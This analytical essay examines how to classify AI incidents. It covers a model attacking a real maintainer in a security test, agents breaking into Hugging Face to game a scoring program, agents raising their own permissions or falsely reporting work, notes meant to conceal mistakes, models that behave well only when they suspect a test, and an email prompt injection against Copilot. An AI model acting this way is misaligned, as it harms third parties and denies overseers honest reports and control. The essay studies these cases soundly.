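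By a rough calculation, test recognition could explain the whole fall in attacks only if the newer models suspected a test in nearly every run. Mythos 5 attacks in about 61% of the runs where it does not suspect a test. If the newer models have exactly the same tendency, and suspicion always prevents an attack, Opus 5 would have to suspect a test in about 98% of its runs to get down to a 1% attack rate, and Mythos 5.1 would have to do so in 99.5%. Suspicion that models never write down could make up some of that, but these rates are so high that I expect training to account for at least part of the fall.

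The institute's own replays suggest the opposite. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack in the invented scenarios, but in the replays both frequently continued the attack they inherited from the real incident. The replays may have looked less like a test because they came from a real transcript. But continuing an attack may also be easier than starting one, and the replay results include preparation, while the figures in the table include only attempted deliveries.

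An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing what a model suspects without changing its training. Researchers could rebuild the scenarios from records of ordinary work until Mythos 5.1 no longer identifies them as alignment tests, even when asked afterwards. If its attack rate then rose to tens of percent, recognition of the tests was the main reason for the low rate. If the rate stayed near 0.3%, training would be the better explanation. Telling Mythos 5 that it is in an alignment test would be an easier experiment but a worse one, because the statement also hints at what the testers want.

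Anthropic could also run the reverse experiment by training two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the newer alignment tasks and one without, and comparing them only on scenarios that neither recognizes as tests. This would check for a third possibility, that the training itself taught the models to behave well in tests. If every training task about limits looks like an alignment test, "respect the limits" and "respect the limits when this looks like a test" earn the same reward, just as reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall did in CoinRun.

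### Can a false belief excuse the attack?

Mythos 5 may have sincerely mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise. An actor who fires a prop gun that somebody else has loaded does not mean to hurt anyone, and an investigator would look for the fault in how the gun was handled. Similarly, the deception may have been part of the exercise as the model understood it. On this account, the model failed to recognize what people intended, so it was not misaligned.

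In the classical vocabulary, though, a false belief is an error, and the investigator still has to find the fault that caused it. The surroundings may have been misleading, which would be an operating fault. The model may have been bad at weighing evidence, which would be a capability limit. Or it may have had a learned tendency to believe whatever allowed it to continue. Each could produce a sincere belief, but they lead to different predictions.

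In the replays, better information changed the model's answers but not its actions, which suggests that misleading surroundings were not the whole cause of the attack. The model's answer to a direct question may not be the belief it acts on, since the question draws attention to something it might otherwise ignore. This objection is reasonable, but it weakens the excuse that the model was misled. Across the models, only 11–57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the others, the chain of thought shows no sign that the model had considered the matter and reached an honest but mistaken conclusion.

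Poor judgment should produce mistakes in both directions, and more capable models should make fewer of them. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project as a sign that the project was bait, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 21%, it noted that the project suited the theme of the exercise, although it had searched for that theme to find the project. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as evidence of a simulation. All 15 arguments favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did.

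The one-sidedness of the bad arguments is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so researchers looking for bad arguments would naturally find them on the side of the wrong answer. The comparison between models does not have this problem, because all of them answered the same question, and neither does another result. In the 25 runs with all 16 additions, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The longer it worked, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. A learned tendency to justify its current task explains this change better than either of the other causes.

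On this evidence, the institute is right to recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. Such statements are unreliable. Mythos 5 said this about real people, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that such awareness appeared in 0.76% of cases when the company used its models internally. A model that behaves well only when it thinks its surroundings are real would therefore sometimes misbehave in ordinary work.

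The excuse is stronger when the belief is true. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which they were. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than its predecessors. Those attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, because the limits on its targets applied whether or not GitHub was real. But they are weak evidence of what Astra would do to an actual maintainer, so Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main analysis of the replays. An investigator can record the broken rule in every such case while being more cautious about predicting real harm.

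### The instructions that closed the intended route

Some of the exercises could not be solved within their rules, because the instructions mistakenly banned access to the network that the intended solution required. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. (These are not the same ten runs as those with actions against real people.) Believing that a target was simulated does not excuse this, because everyone agreed that the forbidden network was simulated and the ban still covered it. The model may have worked out that the ban was a mistake, but it could have reported the contradiction instead of attacking the network.

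The faulty instructions are a specification fault. A model that followed them exactly would have failed the exercise but would not have deceived a stranger, so they cannot be the only fault behind the attack on the maintainer. They contributed earlier, by closing the permitted route, which could activate a tendency to look for forbidden ones. They also made one of the model's bad arguments more tempting. In 34% of its answers about the maintainer, Mythos 5 reasoned that an exercise must have a reliable solution, so the route it had found must be the intended one. In the misconfigured runs, the premise that a reliable solution existed was false through no fault of the model.

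UK AISI says the misconfiguration does not fully explain the behavior, because in some runs the agent acted this way even when it had the instructions it needed. To measure how much the misconfiguration contributed, an investigator would compare how often Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in runs with and without the faulty instructions, excluding runs in which it had found another agent's notes.

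The prompt also did not tell the agents to avoid social engineering or to limit their use of the internet. The institute had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training. In effect, it relied on the model to behave well in a test with the other safeguards switched off.

The institute's open connection was a deliberate, non-malicious fault, because the institute chose to allow access and, by its own account, did not revisit that choice quickly enough as models improved. The connection in Anthropic's tests was a non-deliberate fault, caused by a misunderstanding. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar distinction in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, and adds that the failure common to all the recent incidents was a lack of monitoring. The two faults need different repairs, because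 a check before each test would catch an accidental connection but not one that the testers had approved.

The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests, and is adding live monitoring and checks that every task has a permitted solution. It had none of these safeguards in place for this test in July. The malicious code stayed out of the project because a member of the public grew suspicious and opened it in an isolated environment, and because the maintainer refused to approve it.

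## Classifying incidents in large numbers

The teams that investigated Mythos 5 could edit a transcript and run the model again. People who classify hundreds of incidents usually have only a bug report, a news story or a screenshot. Their studies show that coders can agree fairly well on what such a report describes, but the reports seldom contain the evidence needed to tell a capability limit from a learned goal.

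### Faults that a programmer can fix

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* has the largest collection, with 13,602 bug reports and code changes from 40 open-source projects for building agents. The researchers coded only a random sample of 385 by hand, which gives percentages a margin of error of about five points. Two researchers coded the sample in batches of 25 and settled disagreements by discussion, so they have no figure for how often they would have agreed independently.

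They do give such a figure for an earlier step, choosing the projects. It is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each coder labels 80% of incidents as errors and 20% as misalignment. If they assigned labels at random in these proportions, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of incidents. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. When the two annotators chose projects, their kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.83 after they refined their criteria, which suggests that agreement depends heavily on clear definitions.

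The study sorts its faults into 34 types and 14 categories. The most common root causes are components that expect data in different formats (28%) and changes in outside software (22%). None of the categories covers a wrong goal or any other defect inside a trained model.

This absence follows from how the researchers collected the faults. They used closed bug reports and accepted code changes, which mostly record problems that a project's own programmers could fix. The maintainers of an agent framework cannot fix a goal in a model that another company trained. The researchers also removed reports that nobody could reproduce, which would exclude many elusive faults.

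A few of the 24 "agent behaviour anomalies" could still reflect learned goals. In one, an agent repeatedly gave answers that broke its role instructions. The researchers trace half of the 24 to faulty handling of the agent's state, such as lost context. They may well be right, but a bug report can look the same whether the agent lost an instruction or disregarded it.

They then surveyed 145 practitioners, who rated the relevance of the fault types at an average of 3.97 out of 5. Most said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. One asked for a separate class for output that "looks correct but is logically wrong". The study's example is an agent that reports success when its code does not compile. The proposed class would be useful to programmers, but it would include both faults caused by capability limits and faults caused by learned goals, since either can produce a false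 report of success.

### Scoring posts for signs of scheming

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched screenshots and shared chats on the social network X for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9.

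A post counts if it scores at least 5, which requires clear evidence of behavior that looks misaligned or covert, and an explanation related to scheming that is more plausible than the mundane ones. Claude is instructed to "default to mundane error" when in doubt. In all, 895 posts passed, describing 698 separate incidents. The monthly number rose from 65 to 319, which may reflect wider use of agents or more reporting as well as a change in the models.

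Two human experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. Their agreement was 0.70 on a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. Both figures are respectable, but 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion, so a slightly stricter reading of "less plausible" would remove about three-quarters of the collection.

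The rule did not exclude ordinary errors. The harms that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe include the outage involving Amazon's Kiro and a case where a Google coding tool, told to clear a cache, deleted the user's entire drive. They say the tool misinterpreted the instruction, which sounds like a capability limit. They concede that misinterpreting instructions or failing to foresee consequences may explain the outage and the database deletions better than scheming does.

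They call the boundary between an agent that follows instructions badly and one that has goals of its own "inherently blurred", especially while models are good at some things and poor at others. They expect inability to become a less plausible excuse as models improve. It would be more accurate to call the *evidence* blurred. Asking the model about the same facts, or rerunning it with a clearer instruction, can often separate the two explanations, but neither is possible with only a screenshot. Greater capability doesn't settle the question either, since Mythos 5 was highly capable and Anthropic still began by blaming the test environment.

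Some posts contain part of the answer. In one, OpenAI's coding agent was running in read-only mode. It noted this restriction in its reasoning, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file, so it had evidently registered the limit. In another post, Claude twice assured a user that it had saved some files when it had not. The user lost the data, but the post doesn't show whether Claude had registered that the files were unsaved.

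### "Misaligned" with workers' preferences

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) attributes 179 of 214 workplace incidents, or 84%, to misaligned AI. But the paper calls a system misaligned if it performed a task with traits other than those workers would have preferred, a definition that has little to do with learned goals.

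In one study, 202 workers rated pairs of opposite traits, such as imaginative or practical, for tasks they knew well. OpenAI's GPT-5 then read news reports from the AI Incident Database and judged whether each system had shown an unwanted trait, and whether the incident would still have happened if the system had shown the opposite trait. Two researchers checked these judgments. The kappa for agreement between the two researchers was 0.87, and between their consensus and the model it was 0.90. Both figures are high, but the researchers saw the model's answers before giving their own, which tends to increase agreement.

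High agreement here does not mean that the incidents had similar causes. One involved Legal Genius AI, a tool that invented court cases for a South African legal team. de Miguel Velázquez and colleagues classify it as too imaginative for lawyers who wanted something practical. An investigator would ask whether the tool could have found real cases, or at least reported that it had none. In another, Amazon's system for managing delivery drivers dismissed people based largely on punctuality and could not allow for traffic or weather. The researchers classify it as too fast and not explainable enough. The system seems to have done roughly what its designers asked, so the incident is better classified as a specification fault.

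The question about the opposite trait cannot separate these faults. The most common mismatch was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one. Greater precision would prevent almost any incident, whatever caused the imprecision.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also attribute about three-quarters of the mismatches to developers. They base this on a survey of what 197 developers would have preferred for such tasks, not on the design records of the systems that failed. Where workers and developers wanted the same trait and the system lacked it, they suggest that limits of AI capability may be a reason. Those limits could also be a reason where the two groups disagreed. The results are good evidence that many tools do not suit the people who use them, but the 84% is not an estimate of how many incidents come from wrong goals.

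### Causes that experts infer

The AI Incident Database has its own taxonomy of causes, called Goals, Methods and Failures. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) lists it as one of the two most prominent taxonomies on the site. "Goal" here means the system's purpose, such as driving a car, rather than anything the model learned to pursue.

Outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed, as Pittaras and McGregor (2022) acknowledge in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, so they designed their taxonomy to work from public information. A system's goal is nearly always known and its methods are often knowable, but experts have to infer the technical cause. The database therefore records "potential and likely" causes, which fits the classical definition of a fault as an adjudged or hypothesized cause.

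The categories can be too coarse to show what needs fixing. One entry lists "distributional bias" as the reason Luda, a Korean chatbot, made offensive remarks about minorities. This points to the training data but doesn't establish what the model had learned. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, observe that more information could reveal a more precise cause, such as instructions that led human raters to give biased feedback. In the working scheme, such instructions would be a specification fault, whereas unrepresentative data would be a training fault.

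### Who acted and why

It helps to record how sure the coders are. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, borrow ideas from criminology to study 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026. They rate their confidence that an AI agent performed the act separately from their confidence in the stated reason. The second can be high only if someone has run a controlled comparison or independently corroborated the explanation. Their table groups the incidents into 16 rows, with these ratings:

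| Confidence | Who acted | Why |
|---|---|---|
| High | 13 | 1 |
| High for some incidents in the row, medium for others | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 7 |
| Low | 1 | 8 |

The only high rating for "why" goes to economic experiments in which pricing programs kept prices high without any agreement to do so. Researchers controlled the conditions in those experiments. Anthropic's four break-ins get a high rating for who acted and a medium one for why. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that Anthropic's later revision changed the explanation but not the identity of the models.

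The strict rule for "why" accounts for part of the gap between the columns, but Anthropic's first diagnosis shows why such a rule is needed. A more serious weakness is that the two coders report no measure of their agreement, although they worked independently before resolving their differences. They also chose only from incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed, so the table cannot show how common any cause is.

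One incident appears in both this collection and the one from X. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and then published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. Claude scored this 8 out of 9, the highest score in the collection from X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that the agent's human operator later published its instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behavior. Lemieux and Abouzeid rate their confidence as low on both questions because the operator was anonymous and came forward only later. The ratings are compatible, since Claude's score measures how much the act looks like scheming and the confidence ratings measure how well anyone has established what happened.

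### Three explanations of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents four days later, and the attackers' identity has not been disputed since.

Their purpose has been much harder to establish. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported calls for OpenAI to explain how the model had rationalized its behavior. OpenAI promised a technical report. By autumn, three organizations had each given a different explanation, and Lemieux and Abouzeid compare them.

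Hugging Face concluded from forensic evidence that the agents had apparently inferred that it stored the test's solutions and wanted to use them to cheat. METR, whose team spent six days at OpenAI's offices, found that agents most often joined out of curiosity about the scoring program, which they hoped to trick. OpenAI calls the episode "a failed metagame" and reports that most of the agents already had the correct answer. According to their reasoning text, they believed that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained it by the intended method, but it did not.

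All three explanations support a learned goal in the working scheme, since in each the agents were trying to satisfy a scoring program by means their developer did not want. But they suggest different repairs. If the agents wanted solutions to copy, making clear that the target had none would help. If they wanted to fool the scoring program, OpenAI would have to make it harder to fool. If they already had the answer and misunderstood the scoring, an accurate description of it might have prevented the attack. None of these repairs would remove the underlying tendency. Each explanation may also be right about different agents, because about 1,200 used the shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

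The case for misalignment does not depend on which explanation is correct. METR found that some agents wrote that the activity was out of scope and then joined it. Others refused, and one of them called it "clearly unethical". If the refusing agents ran on the same model as the attackers, that model could both recognize the limit and respect it. Difficulty probably contributed too, as it did when coding models cheated on their tests. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the discussion on the board.

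OpenAI has published other cases in which the act is clearer than the reason. In one, an agent in training could not obtain some earnings data, so it supplied nine figures and said it had copied them from a chart. Lemieux and Abouzeid give the explanation for this a low confidence rating. In another, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes for their own later use that included instructions to conceal mistakes. OpenAI hypothesizes that deceptive answers earned higher rewards in training, which would be a specification fault that led to a learned goal. This explanation has a medium confidence rating. OpenAI has the models, logs and training records, and its explanation is still a hypothesis, so a coder who has only a news story should usually enter "unknown" for the cause.

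### What an incident report would have to contain

Ezell and colleagues give the most practical account of what information investigators need. They divide causes into system factors (such as training and system prompts), contextual factors (such as the task and the tools) and cognitive errors, which are observable flaws in how an agent takes in information, interprets it, decides and acts. Cognitive errors include misreading a user's intentions and putting the wrong goal first, so this framework does not separate a capability limit from a learned goal either. But the information Ezell and colleagues ask for would help an investigator tell the two apart.

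One example from Ezell and colleagues is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a malicious email to extract confidential data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands in the email from a user's requests, or it may have recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. The public advisories do not contain enough information to tell which happened. To decide, Ezell and colleagues would want the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Copilot's defenses.

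The table below matches the main items on their list to the fault classes used here.

| Information | What it helps to decide | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| User's request and system prompt | Whether there was a specification fault in the instructions | The user has the request; the developer or deployer has the system prompt |
| Everything the model received before it acted, including tool output | Whether an operating fault withheld or garbled information | Developer or deployer |
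| Permissions, tool versions, error messages and the tool's state before and after | Whether there was an operating fault around the model | User, deployer or tool provider |
| Logs and change records for the surrounding software | Whether there was an operating fault with nothing wrong in the model | Developer or deployer |
| Reasoning text and full sequence of actions | Which hypothesis to test first: a capability limit or a learned goal | Usually only the developer or deployer |
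| Exact model version, settings and access for reruns | Whether the model has a capability limit or a learned goal | Developer |
| Training data, human feedback, rewards and training methods | Whether the origin was a specification fault or a training fault | Developer |

The lower rows matter most for telling inability from a wrong goal, but users can rarely supply them. After the Replit deletion, for instance, Lemkin could publish what the agent told him but not the input the model received.

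Ezell and colleagues recommend that public reports give the model version, harmless settings, descriptions of the tools and redacted logs. Developers would keep the complete logs and training records for investigators who ask for them. Severe incidents might justify supervised access to the model. METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. For the most thorough investigations, it also proposes experiments that remove part of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. These experiments would provide much better evidence about a fault's origin than the records alone.

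The records needed to classify an incident may be deleted before anyone discovers it. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed with some business customers to store nothing. There are good privacy reasons for this, but if someone discovers an incident two months later, the text the model received may no longer exist, and then nobody can rerun the model from the right point. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing data for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when agents handle purchases.

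Governments could require developers to provide the missing items, but current laws may not cover many of these incidents. California's AI incident reporting law covers deception by a model only if it occurs outside tests designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. As Lemieux and Abouzeid read it, the law appears to exclude nearly all of their incidents.

Voluntary disclosure also omits whatever the developer did not detect. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of its published cases. Transluce, an independent laboratory, studied public records that OpenAI did not control and found similar agent activity in March 2026, two months before the earliest activity then known. A developer also decides when to publish and what to call the behavior, and it has little reason to report the occasions when an agent met an obstacle and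 stopped. Without reports of those occasions, nobody can calculate how often a fault becomes active. Of the records that Lemieux and Abouzeid examined, only the UK AI Security Institute's report allows this calculation, because it gives the total number of runs and the number that went wrong.
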